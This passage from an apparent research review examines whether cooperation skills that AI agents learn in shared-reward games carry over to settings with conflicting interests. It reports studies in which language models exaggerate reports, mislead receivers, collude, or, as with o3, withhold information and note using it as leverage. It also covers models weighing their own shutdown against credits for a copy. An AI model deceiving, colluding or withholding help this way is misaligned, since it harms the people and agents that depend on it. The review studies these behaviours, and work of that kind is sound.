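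Ramesh and colleagues then tested the trained model, without further training, on a group guessing game. Ten copies of the model each name a whole number, and they win if the sum matches a hidden target within 50 rounds. The copies can't see each other's guesses or the number of players. After each round they are told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by cutting their guesses by 5, the total falls by 50, so each copy has to allow for the others reacting to the same message. In two sets of 200 games, the original model won 61.0% and 60.5%, while the Hanabi-trained model won 73.0% and 71.5%.

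Gains of 11 and 12 points in samples of this size are unlikely to be luck. But they are direct transfer from one common-interest game to another, and λ was 1 in both. The trained model also improved on tests with no other player. Its accuracy on questions about tracking events through very long texts rose from 37.2% to 43.6%, and it became slightly better at following instructions. A model that keeps better track of earlier feedback could win more guessing games without understanding the other players any better. Testing whether the gains came from better tracking or from better understanding of other players would have required training another copy of the model on a single-player puzzle.

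### Between Hanabi, poker and tic-tac-toe

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, moved models between games with opposite incentives. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, on Kuhn poker, which has three cards, and on Mini Hanabi, which has eight cards and a top score of 4. A fourth copy, the generalist, trained on all three games. Their training method credits each turn with the rewards that follow it and compares the result with the average for a player in the same seat.

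Each model then played all three games and some harder ones that none had trained on, including Leduc Hold'em, a six-card poker game, and Simple Hanabi, which has a top score of 6. In the competitive games the opponent was a strong computer player, and in Hanabi the model played with itself as a partner. The scores below come from 1,000 games per test. Scores for the competitive games are averaged over moving first and second, and the tic-tac-toe column uses the weaker of two opponents. A perfect player would average zero at both kinds of poker.

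| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Leduc Hold'em | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.66 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 0.07 | −0.13 | −0.61 | 2.02 | 1.79 |
| Poker specialist | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.39 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Hanabi specialist | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.57 | 2.22 | 2.04 |
| Generalist | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.49 | 2.17 | 2.21 |

This is direct transfer between common interest and pure conflict, and it was stronger from conflict to common interest than the reverse. Training on tic-tac-toe raised the Mini Hanabi score by 0.82 points, four-fifths of the Hanabi specialist's gain. The Hanabi specialist hardly improved at tic-tac-toe. It gained a little under half as much as the poker specialist at Kuhn poker and about a third as much at Leduc Hold'em, where it did better than the untrained model when moving second but worse when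 moving first.

Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information and no partner to help, so it is unlikely to teach players to read a teammate's intentions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it teaches basic skills such as planning over several turns. If so, some of the skills these games have in common are general but not especially social.

They also placed the models in two systems in which several copies answer questions together. In one, the copies argue opposing sides in a debate, and in the other they work as a team. The scores are average percentages of correct answers on seven sets of questions, most of them in mathematics:

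| Model | Debate | Teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Poker specialist | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Hanabi specialist | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| Generalist | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. The debate results fit that conclusion, but the poker specialist ties with the Hanabi specialist at teamwork. The differences are also small. One of the seven sets has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by almost half a point.

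The tie gives some support to the view that coordination skills are general, because practice at pure conflict helped a team as much as practice at Hanabi did. But the debate is a weak test of conflict. Although the debaters take opposing roles, they are scored only on whether the final answer is right, so no copy gains from another's loss.

The best evidence that the models became better partners is an analysis of the generalist's mistakes in debates on hard science questions. Failures to work together, such as ignoring another copy's argument, fell by 11.5%, while failures such as formatting errors and repetition fell by about 7%. Yuan and colleagues also quote reasoning in which the Hanabi specialist treated a teammate's giving an answer without closing the conversation as a possible sign that the teammate was unsure. This resembles interpreting a hint in Hanabi, but a selected example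 can't establish how often it happens.

### Social skill or rule-following

The main objection to all this evidence is that the models may simply have become better at following the rules. In Yuan and colleagues' Hanabi games, a badly formatted answer ends the game and forfeits the points, and overlong answers also lose games. When the researchers trained a tic-tac-toe specialist without a penalty for long answers, the share of Mini Hanabi games it lost to overlong answers rose from 9.6% to 20.4%, and its score fell from 50.5% to 38.2% of the maximum. The untrained model scored 30%, so removing the penalty eliminated about three-fifths of the apparent transfer.

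Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues casts doubt on how reliable the transfer is. When they used the same method to train one model on both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, it scored only 24.5% at Mini Hanabi. The untrained model scored higher, and the models trained on just one of the two games scored much higher, at 50.5% and 45.0%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of cooperative games in training, but that doesn't explain why each competitive game helped on its own.

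A defender of the general view could fairly reply to the analysis of mistakes that better formatting would not stop a model from ignoring its colleagues. The defender could also argue that a skill useful at both λ = 1 and λ = −1 should be useful in between. This is less convincing, because the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of Chicken for part of that range. None of the games in these two sets of experiments has mixed motives, so the models never had to settle who gives way.

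### One negotiation game with three incentives

Liao and colleagues did train models on a mixed-motive game, Deal or No Deal, in 2024. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), and each has private point values for them. The players exchange messages and then submit private claims. Both score zero unless their claims add up exactly to the items available.

The researchers started from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those of 2026, and trained it separately at λ = 1, 0 and −1. In each of ten rounds the model played 500 games with itself, and they fine-tuned it on the dialogues that had earned above-average rewards. The best average scores were:

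| Incentive weight | With itself, before | With itself, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| λ = 0 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

The highest possible averages in self-play are 15 at λ = 1 and 7.5 at λ = 0, so the models came about equally close to the limit in both. The method failed at λ = −1, where the model learned to claim the items that the *other* player should receive, which works only with a partner who does the same. The model failed to reach a deal in roughly 95% of preliminary games with people and did not improve against GPT-4.

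This is method transfer. Liao and colleagues report no test of a model at an incentive weight it had not trained on, so the experiment does not measure direct transfer. The dialogues give some reason to expect problems with direct transfer. Models trained at λ = 1 wrote longer messages and often told the partner exactly what each item was worth to them, which a self-interested partner could use against them.

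The gains also came almost entirely from completing more games. In self-play, the share of games that ended in a valid agreement rose from 6.8% to 91.0% at λ = 1 and to 96.4% at λ = 0. In games with people at λ = 0, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29 overall but −0.04 among games that ended in a deal. Training therefore made deals more likely but did not improve their terms.

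Both players in a bargaining problem lose if they fail to agree. But the untrained model often failed for simpler reasons, such as inventing items or contradicting what it had just agreed to. Training reduced the share of inconsistent messages from 27% to 6% at λ = 0. Even after training, only 49% of the games with people ended in a division where neither player could have done better without the other doing worse. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned to follow the game's instructions, and their results support this.

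### From coordination to a dilemma

Economists have tested people on the step that these experiments leave out, from a game about coordination to a social dilemma. Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, had pairs of students play a "weak-link" game for five rounds and then a prisoner's dilemma for five rounds with the same partner. In both games each player chose a number from 1 to 7. If a player chooses x and the partner chooses y, the player's payoffs in cents are:

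| Game | Payoff | Both choose 1 | Both choose 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-link | 60 + 20 × (the lower of x and y) − 10x | 70 | 130 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 140 + 20y − 10x | 150 | 210 |

In the weak-link game, the player with the lower number gains 10 cents for each 1 they raise it, until it matches the partner's. In the dilemma, raising one's number by 1 always costs a player 10 cents and gives the partner 20. The weak-link game is not quite a common-interest game, because the player with the higher number earns less than the partner. Still, neither player can gain by choosing a lower number than the other, and both want to meet at 7.

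All 24 students in this group chose 7 by the second round of the weak-link game. When the dilemma began, 17 of them (71%) again chose 7, the most cooperative action. Another 20 students played the dilemma for two sets of five rounds. Only 15% of them chose 7 at the start of the first set and 30% at the start of the second. The students also guessed their partner's choice, and 20 of the 24 with weak-link experience expected a 7. By the last round, only nine of them still chose it.

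The effect depended on how similar the two games looked. Camerer and Knez gave other pairs the same weak-link game, followed by a dilemma with only three actions. These were numbered 1 to 3 and had the same payoffs as actions 1, 4 and 7 in the longer version, so the structure of the incentives was the same and only the labels and the number of choices had changed. Half of these students began the dilemma with the most cooperative action. Among students who played the three-action dilemma twice, 29% chose it at the start of the first set and 42% at the start of the second, and the differences were not statistically significant.

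So the students carried over an expectation about a particular partner and a particular number, which is direct transfer of a convention rather than of a skill at coordinating with strangers. In a follow-up with groups of three, 73% of students from groups that had coordinated on 7 began the dilemma with a 7, compared with 22% of students from other groups. *Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition* (Myung, 2009) also found that better coordination led to more cooperation in a later prisoner's dilemma. Comparisons between successful and unsuccessful groups are harder to interpret, because the successful ones may have had more cooperative members from the start.

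With changing partners, the effect can disappear even when the games look almost identical. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, Duffy and Fehr (2014) randomly paired students within fixed groups of ten in every round. Both games had the same two actions, X and Y. Players earned 20 each if both chose X and 10 each if both chose Y. If they chose differently, the X player earned nothing and the Y player earned a temptation payoff T. With T at 10, the game is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which nobody gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates. Raising T to 30 makes it a prisoner's dilemma.

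In groups that began with the stag hunt, students cooperated 99% of the time. When T rose, their cooperation fell to 7%, compared with 11% in groups that began with the dilemma. It rose to 100% when T went back to 10. A smaller increase in T, from 15 to 25, also cut cooperation from 68% to 5%.

Duffy and Fehr also asked most of the students how many others in their group would cooperate. On average, those who had just played the stag hunt with T at 10 expected 49% to cooperate in the first round of the dilemma, and 40% did. They still forecast fairly well after the incentives changed, even though their cooperation did not last. But students who began with the dilemma forecast just as well, expecting 56% to cooperate when 60% did, so the forecasts were probably not accurate because of practice at coordination.

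## The view that shared rewards leave agents unprepared for conflicting interests

When Duffy and Fehr raised the temptation to defect, the students in their experiment could read the new payoffs and had met selfish people before. An agent trained only at λ = 1 has no experience with selfish partners, because every partner in its training shared its reward. On the pessimistic view of transfer, the agent's skills depend on that shared reward and will work against it when interests diverge.

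### Assumptions that cost nothing in training

An agent trained on a shared reward can act as if its partner's signals are always honest. A partner that deceived the agent would lower its own reward, so the agent meets partners that are confused or use signals differently, but rarely one that lies. In Hanabi, the rules forbid false hints. If checking a signal takes time or loses points, an agent that checks will score lower than one that doesn't, so training will tend to remove the checking.

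The agent can also treat a partner's odd move as a mistake rather than an attack. Fictitious Co-Play includes weak partners, so when another cook stands idle in Overcooked, the agent may score best by doing that cook's share of the work. A self-interested partner might stand idle so that the agent does its work. Finally, the agent can assume that any outcome the players agree on suits them both, but that isn't true when they rank the possible agreements differently.

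Agents trained only on shared rewards never face conflicting interests, so the argument predicts that they will fail when moved directly into mixed-motive games. The training method could still transfer, because an agent trained afresh among liars might learn to doubt them. The assumption that other agents are honest is the easiest to test, since game theory predicts how much players with different interests can tell each other.

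### How much a biased sender can convey

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, the message isn't binding and the listener can't verify it. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, note that cheap talk allows lying, but that this is not a problem in cooperative games because the players' incentives match.

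In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled communication between agents whose incentives differ. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard version of their model. A sender sees a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message to a listener, who then chooses an action a. The listener loses (a − ω)², so it wants to match the number. The sender loses (a − ω − b)², so it wants the listener to overshoot by b. The sender is in a similar position to a rental website that advises hosts on prices and would like them to charge a little more than is best for them.

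At b = 0 the players have a common interest, and the sender can report ω exactly. When b is positive, the sender has a reason to stop doing so. If the listener believes the reports, the sender gains by reporting ω + b, and once the listener learns to subtract b, the sender gains by adding more.

The sender and listener can keep using vague messages. Suppose the sender says only which of several intervals contains ω, and the listener chooses its midpoint. At the boundary t between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between naming either one, or it would misreport values of ω near t. The action it wants there, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length ℓ and the upper one ℓ′, the midpoints are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b, so each interval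 is 4b longer than the one below it.

If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, they fill the range from 0 to 1 when

Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The first interval has positive length only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. The largest N that meets this condition is the greatest number of distinct messages an equilibrium can support.

At b = 0.05, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three intervals are possible. Their lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at 0.133 and 0.467, and the listener's possible actions are 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. A sender that sees 0.1 prefers an action of 0.15. The closest available action is 0.067, so the sender truthfully names the lowest interval. When b is 0.25 or higher, even two intervals are too many, so the sender conveys nothing.

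The incentive weight λ determines b, the distance between the actions the two players want. If the actions best for their own scores are c apart, then b = c(1 − λ)/(1 + λ). When c is 0.25, cheap talk conveys nothing at λ = 0. At λ = 2/3, b is 0.05, which is small enough for three messages, and at λ = 1 it is zero.

### What a trusting listener loses

A listener trained at λ = 1 might believe every message. A sender that knew this would announce ω + b, or 1 if ω + b exceeds 1. The listener would then miss by b when ω is below 1 − b and by 1 − ω otherwise, for an average loss of b²(1 − b) + b³/3 = b² − 2b³/3. A listener that ignores the messages does best by always choosing 1/2, and its average loss is 1/12 (about 0.083) for any b.

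| Difference in interests, b | Most intervals in equilibrium | Listener's loss in the best equilibrium | Listener's loss if it trusts every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.117 |

Trusting the sender works surprisingly well when the conflict is mild. At every positive b for which an equilibrium conveys any information, a trusting listener does better than one in the best equilibrium, because the trusting listener gets precise messages with a small error while the equilibrium listener gets only vague ones. Trusting the sender becomes worse than ignoring the sender only when b reaches about 0.33. An agent could therefore enter a mixed-motive game wrongly assuming that the sender is honest and lose little by it.

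This holds only because the sender wants an action fairly close to the truth. As λ approaches −1, the gap between the players' preferred actions grows without limit, and a sender that gains from the listener's errors has no reason to stop at a small exaggeration. The model also assumes that the listener can't find out b, or doesn't use it. If the sender always adds b, a listener that subtracts it makes almost no errors, at least until the sender notices.

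### Learning to talk when interests conflict

Early experiments suggested that agents might not learn to communicate unless they shared a reward. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had private values for the items, and the two took turns making proposals until one accepted or time ran out. Some agents earned only their own points (λ = 0), and others earned the pair's total (λ = 1).

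Cao and colleagues also varied what the agents could tell each other. In some runs the agents exchanged strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start, a form of cheap talk. In others they could see each other's proposals, which were binding if the other agent accepted. The scores below are fractions of the highest total that the pair could have earned:

| What the agents could exchange | Self-interested agents | Agents with a shared reward |
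|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Exchanging symbols helped only the agents that shared a reward. A separate network predicted the second agent's private values with 81% accuracy from those agents' messages, but with 25% accuracy from the self-interested agents' messages, close to the 20% it scored without any messages. The self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol. They did better when they could also see proposals, which were binding on the agent that made them.

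This is a failure of method transfer, since the same training method produced a useful language at λ = 1 and none at λ = 0. It doesn't show that an agent trained at λ = 1 would believe a liar. Another experiment by Cao and colleagues comes closer to testing that. They trained one self-interested agent with a community of ten, in which either one or five members were rewarded for the joint total. In test games with those members, the self-interested agent took 97% to 100% of the points it could get when the two exchanged only symbols. When they exchanged only proposals, it took 76% to 88%, or 95% to 100% if each partner had an identifying label.

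The partners in this experiment had trained with the self-interested agent, so inexperience can't explain why they gave up so much. Their reward counted its points as their own, so they had little reason to resist. Training with selfish partners may therefore not be enough to protect an agent that is still rewarded for the joint total. The name tags also made it easier to recognise a partner's type, a skill that ad hoc teamwork tries to teach. The self-interested agent benefited from this at its partners' expense.

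Cao and colleagues took their results to suggest that language needs cooperation to emerge. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) found that partial cooperation is enough. They used a version of the Crawford-Sobel game played on a circle and varied how far the players' interests conflicted. Agents trained with standard methods learned to communicate under partial conflict, and they communicated more when their interests were more closely aligned. The training methods therefore transfer to at least part of the range between common interest and pure conflict.

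In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) showed that a listener can learn how much to trust a sender just from the results of its own actions. They had two simple learning programs play the Crawford-Sobel game with six possible values of ω, running 1,000 simulations for each of 101 values of b between 0 and 0.5. Most pairs reached an equilibrium or came very close, and the sender conveyed less as b grew. At intermediate values of b, it conveyed about as much as in the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. This is successful method transfer, because the same training method worked both with and without a conflict of interest.

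A more recent result depends on the listener continuing to adapt. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) simulates a sender that learns by trial and error and a listener that knows the sender's current habits and always gives the best response to them. With b at 0, the sender learned to provide at least 98% of the benefit of full information, even if its first messages were meaningless. With b at 0.1 or 0.2, the sender never settled on a fixed code. It kept inflating its reports and the listener kept discounting them, so the meanings of the messages cycled. Both players still did better on average than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium.

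Calvano and colleagues expect a listener that adapts more slowly than the sender to do worse, and think the messages might even lose all meaning. An agent with a frozen policy is the extreme case, since it doesn't adapt at all. A test of direct transfer requires freezing the policy, so an agent could fail it even though it would have learned to discount the messages if training had continued.

In the simulations, a sender that reduced its random experimentation very slowly nearly always learned to reveal everything when interests were aligned (b = 0). When interests conflicted, slow reduction eventually lowered the sender's payoff. A designer who tuned the method on common-interest games may therefore choose a poor setting for mixed-motive ones.

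Language models already know how to talk, but a listener still has to work out how to interpret what they report. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the sender in the Crawford-Sobel game, where b measures how far the sender's interests differ from the listener's, and collected 39,569 messages. When b was 0, the models reported the true number exactly. When b was positive, they typically reported the true number plus b, and telling them to be honest made almost no difference. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A listener that trusted such reports would be wrong by about b each time, but it could recover the true number if it knew b.

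The models did not choose the vague messages of the equilibrium on their own, but when the prompt gave the correct number of intervals, GPT-5.5 named a correct interval in 65% to 80% of its messages and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84% to 99%. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that vagueness would not have benefited the senders in their experiment, because the simulated listener had already learned to correct each sender's exaggeration. The models might behave differently where it does. The experiment involved no training on common-interest games, so it can't show any of the three kinds of transfer, but it does show that a sender can change its reports as soon as it reads that its interests differ from the listener's.

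### A liar and a lone witness

In August 2026 Anthropic tested how well its Claude models handle unreliable informants. A model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The instructions did not warn the model that any source might be unreliable. However, the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

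Anthropic suggests that models have rarely encountered senders who try to exploit them, because most applications test how well models carry out users' requests. This resembles the argument about common-interest games, with a user in place of a teammate. But the test did not compare models with different training, so it can't show that shared goals made the Sonnet models gullible.

A second test required the models to trust a single source. Groups of four copies of a model discussed a choice between two options, in situations such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual members also had private facts that, combined with the rest, showed the other option was better. A single copy that had all the facts was right almost every time. Across 400 discussions per model, a majority voted for the better option in about 85%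 of the Mythos 5 groups, but in only 17% to 36% of the groups of other models.

Everyone in each group had the same task, so nobody had a reason to lie. If the models' only problem were too much trust, they should have done well here. Anthropic notes that human groups often fail at such tasks because people don't mention what only they know, or don't insist on it once the others agree with each other. Agents with the same interests can still fail to use honest information, and a general habit of trust would not fix this.

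The two tests also show why making models more suspicious of everyone would not help. An agent that discounts whoever disagrees with the rest would catch the lying scout but also dismiss the colleague with the decisive fact. To tell them apart, the agent has to check what each one contradicts. The scout's lies conflict with other reports about the same facts, while the colleague's information conflicts only with the group's conclusion.

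Mythos 5 did best at both tasks, as we would expect if the two abilities were correlated. But this is weak evidence, because the comparison includes so few models and doesn't correct for general ability.

### Whether agents can learn to doubt

Defenders of transfer can reply that these failures are already shrinking. Newer Claude models came closer to the accuracy of a perfect lie detector in the scout test, and the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models in the group test is very large. Anthropic is less confident that progress will continue by itself. It reports that all the models it tested understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". If that is right, the remaining problem may be quite small, and a suitable prompt might fix it.

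*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested five language models in a game called MixTalk. The sender has private information about a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car, and wants the receiver to judge at least some of it too favourably. The sender can state facts, leave them out or exaggerate. The receiver can check some claims, within a limited budget, before estimating the truth. The sender is penalised if a reliable check exposes a false claim.

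Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, and vice versa. A model that knows how to mislead others therefore may not notice when another model misleads it. This is a problem for the optimistic view, which treats reasoning about other players as a single skill that works in any role.

Mahmud and colleagues then selected successful games from the tournament, summarised the strategies in a written playbook, and added it to the receiver's prompt. The receivers became harder to mislead and scored higher in all three settings, without any change to the models. They probably did not improve simply by distrusting every claim, because a receiver is scored on how accurately it estimates the truth, minus a penalty for checking, so rejecting true claims would have lowered its score.

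The improvement shows that models can learn scepticism easily, but the playbook came from games in which senders had reasons to mislead. This supports the narrower claim that agents need some experience of conflict to learn doubt, and weakens the claim that agents trained to cooperate will remain gullible. None of these experiments tested a listener trained only at λ = 1, with its policy frozen, with a partner that lies, so the size of the initial loss in direct transfer is still unknown.

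## The view that ability carries over but willingness to cooperate does not

The intermediate view of transfer is that an agent keeps the abilities it gained in common-interest games when the incentives change, but its training doesn't determine how it will use them. Suppose an agent trained on shared rewards learns to recognise lies soon after it first meets a liar. It might use that knowledge to protect itself, or it might start lying too.

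### Four abilities and the games that need them

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). Its examples of propensities include spite and a preference for a particular idea of fairness.

Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities that cooperation may require. Understanding is enough when two researchers want to collaborate and one doesn't mind which problem they choose, because that person only needs to know what the other prefers. In a stag hunt, the players also need communication. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the first does best to hunt the stag, because the other will be hunting it too.

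Talk may fail in Chicken, because a driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard. Commitment works better, since a driver who visibly can't turn the wheel leaves the other driver no reason to go straight. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure cooperation with a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does. Players who can't bind themselves need institutions, such as norms or courts, that change the payoffs or link one round to the next.

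In common-interest games, agents mainly practice understanding and communication. Players who share a reward have no reason to break a promise, so an agent never has to make its own promises credible or judge whether to trust someone else's. It may learn conventions, which Dafoe and colleagues count as a simple institution, but not rules that restrain cheating. So even if ability carries over, an agent trained on Hanabi or Overcooked may have only half the skills it needs in a mixed-motive setting.

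### One inference with two uses

In a small game, an agent can use the same inference to help its partner or to cheat it. A prize is in one of two boxes. The agent knows which one, and its partner has a guess that is right half the time. The partner gives a hint about its guess, for example by asking about the box on the left. The agent may then name a box, losing 1 point if it does, and the partner will believe whatever it says. If the partner opens the box with the prize, the two split 10 points. If the partner opens the empty box, the prize shrinks to 8 points and the agent keeps all of it.

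| Partner's guess | What the agent does | Agent's score | Partner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Says nothing | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Correct | Names the empty box | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Wrong | Says nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong | Names the winning box | 4 | 5 | 9 |

At λ = 1 the agent maximizes the total, so it speaks only when the hint shows that the guess is wrong, and it tells the truth. At λ = 0 it speaks only when the guess is correct, and it lies. Reading the hint raises the agent's average reward by half a point in both cases, from 9 to 9.5 at λ = 1 and from 7 to 7.5 at λ = 0.

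The skill can be useful at both ends of the range and still lose its value in the middle. Correcting a wrong guess earns the agent 4 + 5λ, compared with 8 for silence, so correcting is better only when λ is above 0.8. Lying about a correct guess earns 7, compared with 5 + 5λ for silence, so lying is better only when λ is below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent does best by staying silent whatever the hint, so an agent that can't read hints does just as well.

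The lie also works only if the partner trusts the agent. A partner that knew the agent's incentives would take silence as a sign that it had guessed wrong, and would switch boxes.

Research on people gives some support to the idea that helping and deceiving draw on the same skill. A review of human studies, *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, argues that liars need to infer what the other person already knows and expects. But "understanding others" covers several abilities. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Understanding that people want different things and understanding who has had access to a piece of knowledge both predicted how the children's lying developed. Understanding false beliefs did not, although that seems closest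 to what the box game requires. Mahmud and colleagues' finding that models good at misleading were often poor at noticing deception also suggests that these abilities are separate. An agent might therefore keep its skill when the incentives change but lose it when its role changes, for example from misleading others to noticing deception.

### When better cooperation does harm

With more than two players, some agents can cooperate at everyone else's expense. Dafoe and colleagues' examples include bidders who rig an auction, students who share exam answers, and criminals who use reputation systems on the dark web to find reliable partners. Language-model agents have also colluded in experiments. Such collusion can occur without any failure of skill, and better coordination makes it more harmful.

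The same abilities also help with coercion. Understanding a rival includes knowing its weak points, and an agent that can make its promises believable can also make its threats believable. Coercion isn't always harmful, though. Contracts, for example, support cooperation largely because breaking them brings a penalty.

More ability can even reduce cooperation between two players whose goals stay the same. If both know that a prisoner's dilemma will last ten rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the tenth. If each also knows that the other knows this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Dafoe and colleagues point out that players can follow this argument back to the first round only if they can reason about each other's knowledge through at least as many steps as there are rounds. Players who reason through fewer steps may keep cooperating and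 earn more.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits its participants, while gains in coercive skill partly cancel out when everyone improves, much as training both players in a chess match leaves the balance between them unchanged. They add that larger cooperative groups have tended to outlast smaller, parasitic ones in biological and cultural evolution.

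The argument that the gains cancel out is plausible, but it holds only if both sides gain equally. In the box game, a partner that can interpret silence cancels the agent's advantage, while a partner that can't loses everything. The evolutionary argument is weaker, because the groups that survived may have survived at the expense of those they excluded.

In a seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) series, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued more cautiously that the foundation should first advance skills that reliably improve social welfare, and leave aside those that serve manipulation or coercion equally well. They called this differential progress. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* leaves open whether such selective development is possible.

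Dafoe and colleagues suggest two cooperative abilities that may be harder to use against others. The first is cheap talk, because a listener can ignore messages that do it no good. But this protects only a listener that notices the harm, and the trusting partner in the box game does not. The second is making commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, rather than ones that a single player can impose. Requiring consent is a better safeguard against threats, but it protects only those who sign. For example, sellers can all agree to fix prices without their customers' consent.

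### Separating willingness from ability

Common-interest games can't show whether an agent is willing to cooperate. When both players receive the same reward, a selfish agent and an altruistic one both try to maximise it, so they will behave identically if they are equally able. A high score in Hanabi is therefore evidence of ability, but almost no evidence of whether the agent is selfish or altruistic. Testing that requires a game in which helping the other player doesn't increase the agent's own reward.

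*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game in which players neither gain nor lose revenue by helping others. Ten copies of a language model play for 20 rounds. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other copies hold at the start. Copies can request and send information without limit, and they keep what they send. They are all prompted to maximise the group's revenue, but each copy earns revenue only from its own tasks.

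Yadav and colleagues then automated half of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, any shortfall should come from copies not sending what others need. With automatic answers, it should come from copies failing to ask or to submit finished work. The scores are percentages of the tasks that perfect play would complete:

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests (tests willingness) | Automatic answers (tests ability) |
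|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |

OpenAI's o3 had the ability to cooperate but mostly didn't use it to help others, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed nearly the opposite pattern, with less ability but more willingness to help. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of the reward for a task, almost tripled o3's output. In 39.3% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, although the game had no trading.

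The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is less convincing. It answered 94.6% of requests in normal play, and the bonus raised its output by only a fifth. Automating the requests should have made its work easier, but its score fell by two-thirds. Perhaps it had trouble processing so many requests at once, in which case the middle column measures more than willingness.

The instructions made this a common-interest game, so a language model can withhold help even when its stated goal is the group's success. The argument about identical behaviour holds for agents that act to maximise the shared reward, which o3 evidently did not do.

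In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) went further and made help costly. They reason that an agent that cares about its partner will keep helping when their interests diverge, while an agent that helped only because the two shared a goal will stop. In their simulation, models earn credits to pay their running costs and shut down if their balance falls below zero. A model chooses between packages that give different amounts of credits to itself and to another model.

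The experiments also varied the description of the other model and whether future partners would learn of the model's choice. GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous when its choices were public, which suggests concern for its reputation. It often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to a copy called its "continuation", but almost never did so for an otherwise identical copy called a "fork". Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly every partner as highly as its own, and making its choices public had little effect. Similar generosity can therefore come from different motives, which would lead to different behaviour once reputation stopped mattering.

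Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can greatly alter these results, and the models could often identify the setting as artificial. Both experiments tested finished models without varying their training, so they are not evidence of transfer in any of the three senses. They do show that a model can have the ability to coordinate without being willing to cooperate.

### Habits of helping

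Some willingness to cooperate may also carry over, contrary to the strict version of the intermediate view. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely regardless of why the agent took them, so an agent that has earned reward by helping in millions of games may go on helping in mixed-motive settings.

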